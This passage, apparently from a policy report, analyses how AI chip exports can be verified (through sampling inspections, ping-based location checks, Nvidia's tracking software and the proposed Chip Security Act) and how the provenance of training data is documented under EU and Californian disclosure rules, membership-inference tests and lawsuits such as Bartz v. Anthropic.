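The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the chips that should be there, choose from it at random, and can reach every chip they choose. It also assumes that they always recognise a missing chip and that nobody moves chips between sites to fill the gaps. The last two assumptions are less likely to hold if smugglers have advance notice. Allen cites a press investigation which found that smugglers warned of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

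Sampling is also harder because chips usually disappear a server at a time. Inspectors might save effort by checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers, for a total of 304. But if the missing 1 per cent consists of whole servers, they have only 38 independent samples, and their chance of finding a gap falls to about 32 per cent. To get back to 95 per cent, they would have to sample about 300 servers, though checking one chip in each would be enough.

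| What is missing | What inspectors choose at random | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of chips | 300 chips | 95% |
| 1% of chips, half of them hidden by convincing fakes | 300 chips | 78% |
| 1% of chips, as whole servers | 38 servers of eight chips | 32% |
| 0.1% of chips | 300 chips | 26% |

A gap as large as the one at Megaspeed would be easy to find. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips really were missing, a random sample of ten would include at least one missing chip about 99 per cent of the time. The obstacles would be getting the import list and getting into the buildings.

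Inspectors can guard against fake labels by switching on the sampled machines and reading the serial numbers from the chips. A chip that can sign its reply with a secret key is even harder to imitate, and the proposed Chip Security Act would require the hardware to help establish its location. Inspectors also have to repeat their visits. Epoch AI quotes a report that a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as allegedly smuggled.

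If inspectors find all 300 sampled chips, they can be about 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent are missing. In a country with a million chips, nearly 10,000 could still be missing, enough to train the invented model. To have the same chance of detecting a loss of 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000.

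## Checking where an exported chip is

An inspector who finds a chip in a Malaysian data centre on Monday can't know that it will still be there on Friday, and weekly visits would be expensive. Ping-based location verification is quicker, but it works only if the chip is switched on and connected to a network. Someone sends the chip a "ping", a short message that engineers use to test a connection, and times the reply to work out the farthest away the chip could be.

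### From a reply time to a distance

Recent accelerators each contain a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, and whoever runs the check has the matching public key. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server confirms the signature and records how long the round trip took. The number must be new each time, because otherwise someone could record a reply and play it back later from a computer beside the server.

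Signals travel along glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. They have to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between server and chip:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a chip should be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore receives its reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 500 kilometres of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there. Any reply within about 19 milliseconds would rule China out. But a reply after 60 milliseconds only places the chip within 6,000 kilometres, an area that includes nearly all of China as well as India and Japan. The chip may well be in Johor behind a slow connection, but the reply can't confirm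 that.

Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through glass. A cautious inspector could therefore allow 150 kilometres for each millisecond of reply time, and the 5-millisecond reply would still mean the chip is within 750 kilometres.

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables take detours, network equipment queues messages, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, so the server can repeat the check many times and keep only the fastest reply. A single genuine reply in 5 milliseconds proves that the chip was within 500 kilometres at that moment.

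The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark server next to a data centre there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. If the chip took 2 milliseconds to sign its reply, it could never pass. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the precision of delay-based methods at between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method of calculation and other conditions.

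### What the result depends on

A smuggler in Shenzhen can delay a reply but can't sign a random number before it arrives. An accomplice's computer in Singapore wouldn't help. Without the chip's key, it would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the landmark server would time the whole journey. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that deliberate delay would also look suspicious, since it enlarges the area where the chip could be. A larger area is a reason to investigate, but a congested or rerouted line has the same effect.

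Some designs estimate a chip's location, rather than only ruling out places it can't be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining distances from several landmark servers, or using past delays to calculate the most likely position. These estimates can be more precise than a maximum distance, but they aren't guaranteed to be correct. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that unusually fast connections can make a chip seem to be somewhere else. The maximum distance doesn't have this weakness, because it already assumes the fastest possible connection. It is often enough for export controls, and IAPS recommends adding this narrower check to chips as soon as possible.

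The reply shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. If someone copied the key out of a chip, any computer near the landmark server could sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore suggests better physical protection for the key, which would make the check much more trustworthy than on existing chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose identifying each chip by characteristics of its hardware. Their method recognised up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it could tell a million chips apart. The landmark servers need protection too, since an attacker who controlled one could falsify its timings.

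A chip in a crate can't reply, so the method can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. A regulator would need a chip registry to notice which chips never reply. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, labels moved from real servers to dummies could have fooled an inspector, but the dummies could not have signed a random number. The buyer could still have claimed that the servers were in storage.

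### Comparing pings with other checks

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the available methods in a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explained the results in an October 2026 interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* The report covers five families of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes pings, satellite positioning (GPS) and working out a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

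A method for checking a chip's location had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. According to IAPS, GPS can locate a device to within 3 to 100 metres, but equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that the signal often doesn't get through a data centre's walls.

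Avellar and Grunewald rate some of the same methods differently, as the table shows.

| Method | CSET team's finding | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Meets all four criteria | High |
| Ping-based verification | Meets all four criteria | High |
| Mail-in inspection | Not secure enough | High |
| Video inspection | Not secure enough | Medium |
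| Inventory management tools | Not secure enough | Not rated |
| GPS or network mapping | Not secure enough | Not rated |

The clearest disagreement is about mail-in inspections. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, an official picks serial numbers at random and gives the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This would disrupt data centres only slightly, since they already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. But Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner might send a replica, or a different chip with a false serial number. Embassy staff would have to detect the substitution, so the high rating depends on their training and equipment.

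The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. With so many scenarios, this result is unlikely to depend on one particular choice of numbers, but all of them share the model's basic assumptions about how smugglers behave and how well each check works. Pings could also find more chips per dollar and still miss most of the diverted ones.

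Pings probably do well because their cost rises slowly with the number of chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's built-in software would cost under $1 million to develop, and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the servers covered a million chips, the higher figure would come to $12.50 per chip per year.

Feldgoise nevertheless told Tavenner that pings have "serious limitations." The CSET team thinks location checks give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. The team therefore considers physical inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result. It recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

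### Nvidia's own location software

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the method on H100s, although Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that data centres could install to monitor their GPUs. *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*, a heise online article that cites Reuters, reports that the company had privately shown how the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. At the time, Nvidia described the service as optional and said that its GPUs contained no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

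By November 2026 the software, now known as Fleet Intelligence, was no longer optional for some cloud providers. Early that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) confirms that the software uses communication delays along with other data from the servers.

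Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If 100,000 of them were B200s, they would provide about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power, based on the total implied by Epoch AI's estimates. The requirement also leaves out companies that buy GPUs for their own use.

Nvidia doesn't depend on the cloud provider whose claim it is checking, so this counts as verification. But Nvidia sells to that provider and could lose it as a customer by checking strictly. Stanciuc reports that BIS, which has no such conflict of interest, uses the records in its audits. The evidence would be stronger still if BIS or an independent auditor ran some of the landmark servers and timed the replies itself.

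### What the Chip Security Act would require

The proposed US Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would cover the most advanced AI chips and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clause, which would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It would also have to use techniques that are feasible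 on the day the Act becomes law, which favours existing features over new hardware.

The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure, and the bill lists periodic on-site audits as one possibility. Rehman reads the text as letting the Commerce Department choose among about four options, any one of which would be enough. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, presents this flexibility in *The Chip Security Act* as an advantage for data centres that have no outside connection. But it also means the Act could take full effect without any chip replying to a ping.

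Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. The wording permits predictable audits but doesn't appear to stop the Commerce Department from demanding unannounced ones. Rehman also complains that the deadlines are longer than in the May 2025 version.

Supporters sometimes overstate the bill's protection against kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). The clause therefore limits what the Commerce Department can demand under this Act, but a manufacturer could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and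 Congress could require one in another law.

The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November the Chip Security Act was still one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version.

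On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that committee members want the bills included in the final defense package. The group probably includes the Chip Security Act, though the article doesn't name it. The endorsement improved the Act's prospects, but it was still unsettled whether the final bill would include the Act.

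### The arguments over the Act

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the House bill and once designed computer chips, says Nvidia was more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that the company's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this."

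Foster said they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. The only source for the account is therefore a politician who wants the bill to pass. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced it would require location software at cloud companies around the world, which makes the account much easier to believe. It is no longer plausible that companies can't check the location of connected chips whose owners cooperate. It is much less clear how well the checks would work against a determined smuggler, since a demonstration with a willing owner doesn't test that.

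Security is a more serious concern. Making a chip respond to outside messages gives attackers another possible way in, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* warns that the bill would create new problems. Supporters reply that pings use a signing feature the chips already have. A ping also needs to reveal very little. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which the chip starts the exchange itself and proves only that it is in a permitted area. Nvidia's monitoring software sends an outside service data on how heavily customers use their GPUs, so a customer worried about confidentiality might reasonably prefer the ping.

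Foreign buyers may not trust an American location check, even one that reveals very little. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the company's H20 chip. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed both location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips (quoted in Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia denies that its chips have a kill switch or a backdoor. A few days after the summons, a senior US official said that Washington was exploring software or physical changes to track chips better (Bloomberg Government, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025).

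The worry that tracking could lead to remote control has some basis in the history of the proposal. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. IAPS lists disabling or slowing a chip among the actions regulators could take if they can't confirm its location. The bill requires none of these measures, but a buyer planning to use the chips for five years has to consider what Congress might do later.

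IAPS suggests that buyers could also benefit from accepting location checks. If a Malaysian data centre could prove that its chips had stayed in Malaysia, the US government would have less reason to restrict sales to the whole country. That could be valuable now that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia need a licence. But buyers would benefit only if BIS loosened its rules for those who accept the checks.

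### Who is using the chip

Tech Policy Press also objects that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or helping an intermediary with links to China train a model. A ping can't distinguish between these uses. If the invented developer's 10,000 accelerators are in Johor and all reply within 5 milliseconds, they will reply just as fast when the operator rents some of them to a Chinese-owned start-up.

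Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat a chip's location, its user and its use as separate questions. Customer checks, such as those under the November rule on remote access, are meant to identify the user. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia says it is applying that rule worldwide and wants Congress to give it a basis in law.

To check how chips are used, Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's stated plans for the chips with its known line of business, but they rate this check's effectiveness as low. They give a medium rating to audits of how much computing capacity a cloud company provides to each customer.

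IAPS notes that a large group of active chips in one area might indicate that someone is training an AI model. The 10,000 chips in Johor would be enough to train the invented model, but they could also be used to answer users' questions. Telling the two uses apart requires records of the jobs, or chips that can attest to the work they ran.

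## Where training data came from

Text is harder to trace than a chip, which an inspector can physically locate, because a text can exist in thousands of places and anyone who copies it can drop the author's name or change the wording. A useful record of a training dataset has to show where someone collected the text, what permission they had, how they or later holders changed it, and whether a developer used it to train a particular model.

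### How one web page loses its history

Suppose a nurse writes an article about treating burns and posts it on her website. A line at the bottom gives her name and allows non-commercial reuse with credit. A reader pastes the article into a public forum without that line. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, then saves the forum page and records its address. The address is accurate but doesn't lead back to the nurse, and the only terms of use anyone can find are the forum's.

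A web crawl might collect a nurse's article in French and a nearly identical copy from a forum. When a company filters the crawl to build a dataset, its software keeps the forum's copy and deletes the nurse's. The company then translates the remaining copy into English, which changes the file's hash, and a search for the nurse's French sentences finds nothing. Unless the company kept the French version and a log of each step, nobody can show how the text changed.

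Finally, a developer buys the dataset and has a language model rewrite the article as 20 questions and answers. The developer labels them as synthetic (AI-generated) data and lists the language model as their source. The developer might then train a new model on all 20, or drop them when changing the data mixture a week before the training run. The stored files look the same either way, so only a record of the run can show whether the new model was trained on them.

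Nobody can recover this history from the finished text. Each holder has to write down its part at the time.

### Datasheets, audits and a business standard

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) proposed the best-known form of dataset documentation in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with a datasheet describing how they behave. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. A good datasheet can therefore cover the data's origin, permissions and changes, but the creators can't know which developers will later train on it.

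Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that documents describing training datasets retrospectively present a series of improvised decisions as a tidy story. They rarely explain why the creators chose one source or filter over another. That is a serious gap for someone investigating bias, but it matters less to a publisher, who mainly wants to know whether its articles are in the dataset.

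Creators also get basic facts wrong or omit them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit by the research group of the same name, covered 1,858 datasets in 44 collections. Developers use these for fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Legal and AI experts traced the datasets to their sources and compared the licences there with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70 per cent of datasets, and their error rate was above 50 per cent. Many of the errors made the terms look more permissive than the creators intended.

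A dataset's licence, even if correct, may not match the terms of the material inside it. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024) examined nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than 33 per cent had restrictive licences, but over 80 per cent of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions.

Permission changes over time. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) studied 14,000 web domains and their robots.txt files, in which site owners list what crawlers may not visit. In about a year, owners had completely closed off at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28 per cent. Terms of service, which crawlers can't read as easily, restricted 45 per cent of C4. Since July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on sites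 new to its network. A record of permission therefore needs the date of the crawl and a copy of the terms on that day. Even then, the absence of a restriction shows only that the owner hadn't objected.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, designed a shorter form of documentation for businesses that buy and sell data. Version 1.0 of its standard (2024) has 22 fields, including the dataset's identifier, the datasets it derives from, how it was generated, its licence and the location of any consent documents. If every seller filled in the identifiers, a buyer could trace a translated dataset back to the original, but would be relying on the sellers' own accounts. In 2025 the standards organisation OASIS set up a committee to develop the work further.

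### The European and Californian rules

The main change since 2025 is a legal duty to document training data. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the duty began. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

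Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must name every public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data they used for a given type of content, such as text or images. For material they crawled themselves, they must name their crawlers, give the dates of crawling and list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Small companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Other parts of the form cover users' data, synthetic data and the removal of illegal content.

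The Commission asks for much less detail about licensed data, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because the rights holders already know their own contracts. The developer of the invented model would tick "yes" for commercial licences and "text" for the type of content. It wouldn't have to name the publishers or reveal that their share was 30 per cent. For the size of its training data it would tick "more than 10 trillion" tokens, as would a developer that used 200 trillion.

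The list of domains is the most useful part for rights holders, but it is loosely defined. In *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, Bertuzzi (2025) points out that it is unclear whether developers should rank domains separately for each type of content, and how they should measure size. If a developer crawled 10 million domains, the list would leave out 9 million. The Commission recommends that developers tell owners of omitted domains, on request, whether they used their content, but answering is voluntary. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the developer used a particular work.

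California's training data disclosure law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics that disclosures must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. The law requires only a "high-level summary" and sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it by suing under its general unfair competition law.

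The first Californian disclosures are very broad. OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, without distinguishing between its systems. Orr notes that copyright holders can't tell from this whether OpenAI used their work. xAI's disclosure also lists broad groups.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU, is more informative. The nurse in Lyon can learn from it that OpenAI used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and can search the archive's index for her own site. The summary also names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, so she can look for it in her server's logs and block it from now on. OpenAI says the crawler is designed to obey robots.txt.

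She can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI trained on her article. OpenAI doesn't state which of Common Crawl's many snapshots it used. It lists types of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", instead of domain names. It answers "Other" to the yes-or-no question about commercial licences, and explains that it has "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

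OpenAI's dates are also puzzling. It gives the period of its crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. According to Popular AI, OpenAI reported in California that it began collecting data around 2018. One possible explanation is that another organisation saved the earlier pages and OpenAI obtained them later. In that case, the nurse would need to know which organisation it was, and a regulator with both documents could reasonably ask.

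Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has several of the same gaps.

| Information the EU form requires | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, no snapshot given | Common Crawl, no snapshot given, and unnamed datasets from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Commercial licences with rights holders | "Other" | Yes |
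| Crawler and dates | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Top 10 per cent of crawled domains | Types of site only | Types of site only |
| Publicly available models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among others | Types of model only |

### Scoring the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to score the European summaries. It splits the form into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave a contact address, and marks each one 0, 0.5 or 1. It gives important checks more weight and combines the results into two scores, one for transparency (clear and complete information) and one for usefulness (whether people can find the document and act on it).

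A review in January 2026 found only four labelled summaries of training data and one similar document. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss open model Apertus scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33 and 25 per cent. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

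Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement in August. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group that Blankvoort and Pandit belong to, now lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appear to need one and don't have it. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 gets a C and a D+. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

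These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, so they can be high when there is little to fill in. Bria AI, which reports training only on licensed images, got an A for usefulness even though the form requires very little detail about licensed data. A developer could also get an A for a complete but false summary. One researcher did the scoring and a colleague checked it, which is less reliable than having two people score separately. The finding about missing domain names doesn't depend on the scoring, and anyone can confirm it by opening the documents.

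The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of these companies had published no summary of their training data.

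### Testing a model for a text

An outsider who doesn't trust a summary can try to test the model itself. Models usually predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they weren't. A membership-inference test measures how well the model predicts a given text and classifies the text as training data if the prediction is unusually good.

These tests work badly on large language models. Researchers often score them by how frequently they rank a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. Large models are trained on most texts only once or a few times, and texts outside the training data often share passages with texts inside it. Some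 earlier tests succeeded partly by detecting dates, because the outside texts were newer. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) used much more computing power, but their scores still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Such results are too weak to prove that a developer used a particular article. Suppose a test flags 15 per cent of the texts a developer used and 10 per cent of those it didn't. If the developer used 500 of a publisher's 1,000 articles, the test would flag 75 of those 500 and 50 of the rest, so 40 per cent of the flagged articles would be ones the developer hadn't used.

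A publisher can get better evidence by planning ahead. It generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random, and hides it on many of its pages. A later model that wasn't trained on those pages has only a one in 1,000 chance of predicting the hidden string better than the other 999. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested a similar idea in *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks*. They could reliably detect random-looking strings in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, if the strings occurred at least 90 times.

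In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted whole invented passages. Their test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 for long passages repeated 1,000 times, but failed for shorter ones with fewer repeats. Planting text is therefore an option for a newspaper with a large archive, but hardly for a nurse with one article. Developers also routinely delete repeated text, and a model that paraphrased the article would leave out the random string.

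None of these tests can establish permission. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that querying a model cannot reveal whether the people in the data gave consent. The paper adds that showing a developer's list of sources is complete is much harder than testing a suspected source, because an outsider has to guess what is missing.

### What a lawsuit uncovered at Anthropic

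A court can order a company to hand over its internal records, a procedure called discovery. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in California in 2024. Records from the case showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections in 2021 and 2022, including at least five million from Library Genesis. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

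Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use, which needs no permission under American copyright law, and that the company could scan books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library, so the source of a copy still mattered.

Anthropic agreed to a settlement of at least $1.5 billion, which received preliminary approval in September 2025. It covers about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. That is far fewer than seven million because the collections contained many duplicates, and the settlement includes only books with a standard book number and a timely US copyright registration. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The settlement releases it from claims over its past conduct but does not license future training, and authors can still sue over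 what its models write.

The case gave authors far better evidence of origin than any published summary. They could look up a title and learn that Anthropic had downloaded it from a named pirate library, but not whether Anthropic had trained Claude on it. Anthropic said at the time of the settlement that it had not used the pirated copies in any publicly released model, and the settlement left that statement untested. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions printed material only once, where it says that some data comes from "acquired physical texts".

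Discovery is also slow, expensive and easy to disrupt. In *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI, the newspapers' experts had to search the training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased a set of search results, apparently by accident. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure and file names, so the lawyers said they could no longer tell from the results where the company had used the articles.

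Future cases may produce less evidence. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government has told a New York court that AI training is fair use. If courts widely accept this view, fewer cases may reach discovery, although *Bartz* suggests that cases about pirated copies still could.

### When the author is another model

Synthetic data is the hardest case because the term covers two different things. When a model rewrites the nurse's article, the article is the source, and the developer could record it next to each question and answer. If the developer instead asks a model for 20 questions about burns, the source is the model's weights, which nobody can divide into contributions from individual pages. The developer can then record only the model's name and version, plus whatever someone has documented about that model's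 own training data.

Readers can trace GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data only a short way through OpenAI's summary. The summary lists GPT-5.6 as one source, but GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Luna, Sol and Terra, and the AI Accountability Lab found a summary only for Luna. OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models" that it doesn't name. The Commission requires a general description of such models' training data if it is known and rights holders need it, or if omitting it would let a developer get around the rest of the form. OpenAI gives no such description.

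The Commission's concern is reasonable. If the invented developer had another model rewrite 3 trillion of its 14 trillion unlicensed tokens, and the text stayed the same length, it could report them as synthetic. Its reported unlicensed share would fall from 70 to 55 per cent, although the same authors had written the originals. To prevent this, an auditor would need the rewriting model's inputs as well as its outputs.

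### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers have good reason to keep some of this information secret. xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that even a partial list of sources would show rivals what to collect, and that the state is forcing it to speak and taking its property.

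A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown that its data was unusually sensitive. California says it wants only a general description and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by the end of the month. One of its judges asked where the state's power to demand information ends, which is a fair question because the law's 12 topics are loosely worded.

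The argument for secrecy is strongest for the proportions of a developer's sources and the filters it applies, because finding these takes expensive experiments. The Commission doesn't require developers to disclose either. The argument is weaker for the names of large websites, because rivals can easily think of them and the sites' owners can often see the crawlers in their logs.

Privacy is a better reason not to publish a whole dataset. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical details, and publishing the data would spread them further. OpenAI says its filters "reduce" personal information, so some presumably remains. European data-protection authorities are still deciding how their rules apply to collecting such data. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that in July they opened a consultation on draft guidelines for web scraping.

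Outsiders could check a dataset without the developer publishing it. Shen and colleagues describe "membership access", in which a person submits a document and learns only whether it is in the training data. An independent body could run the search on the developer's files, so rivals would learn little about the data mixture. Even a yes or no can reveal something private, such as whether a named patient posted on a clinic's forum, so the body would have to limit searches to people with a right to the text. It would also have to search the original crawl and the logs of later changes, because a search of only the final training files could miss an article that the developer had collected and then altered or removed.

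## Who did the labelling and on what terms

A developer's training files might contain a question about burns, an answer that one person wrote, and another person's score for it. The files won't usually name either person or record what they earned, and customers can't learn this by using the model.

### From tagging pictures to writing marking schemes

Labelling once consisted mostly of short tasks, such as drawing a box around each pedestrian in a photograph for a self-driving car. Tubaro classes this work, along with recording and transcribing speech, as preparation for training. People also check a finished system's output, and some do the system's task themselves when it can't. Content moderators sort violent and sexual material to remove it and to train filters that recognise it.

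Chatbots created demand for longer tasks, in which workers write the reply a helpful assistant should give and score the model's own attempts. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, explains why developers then turned to experts. A program can automatically test whether code runs, so a model can learn coding by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed marking schemes that define a good one.

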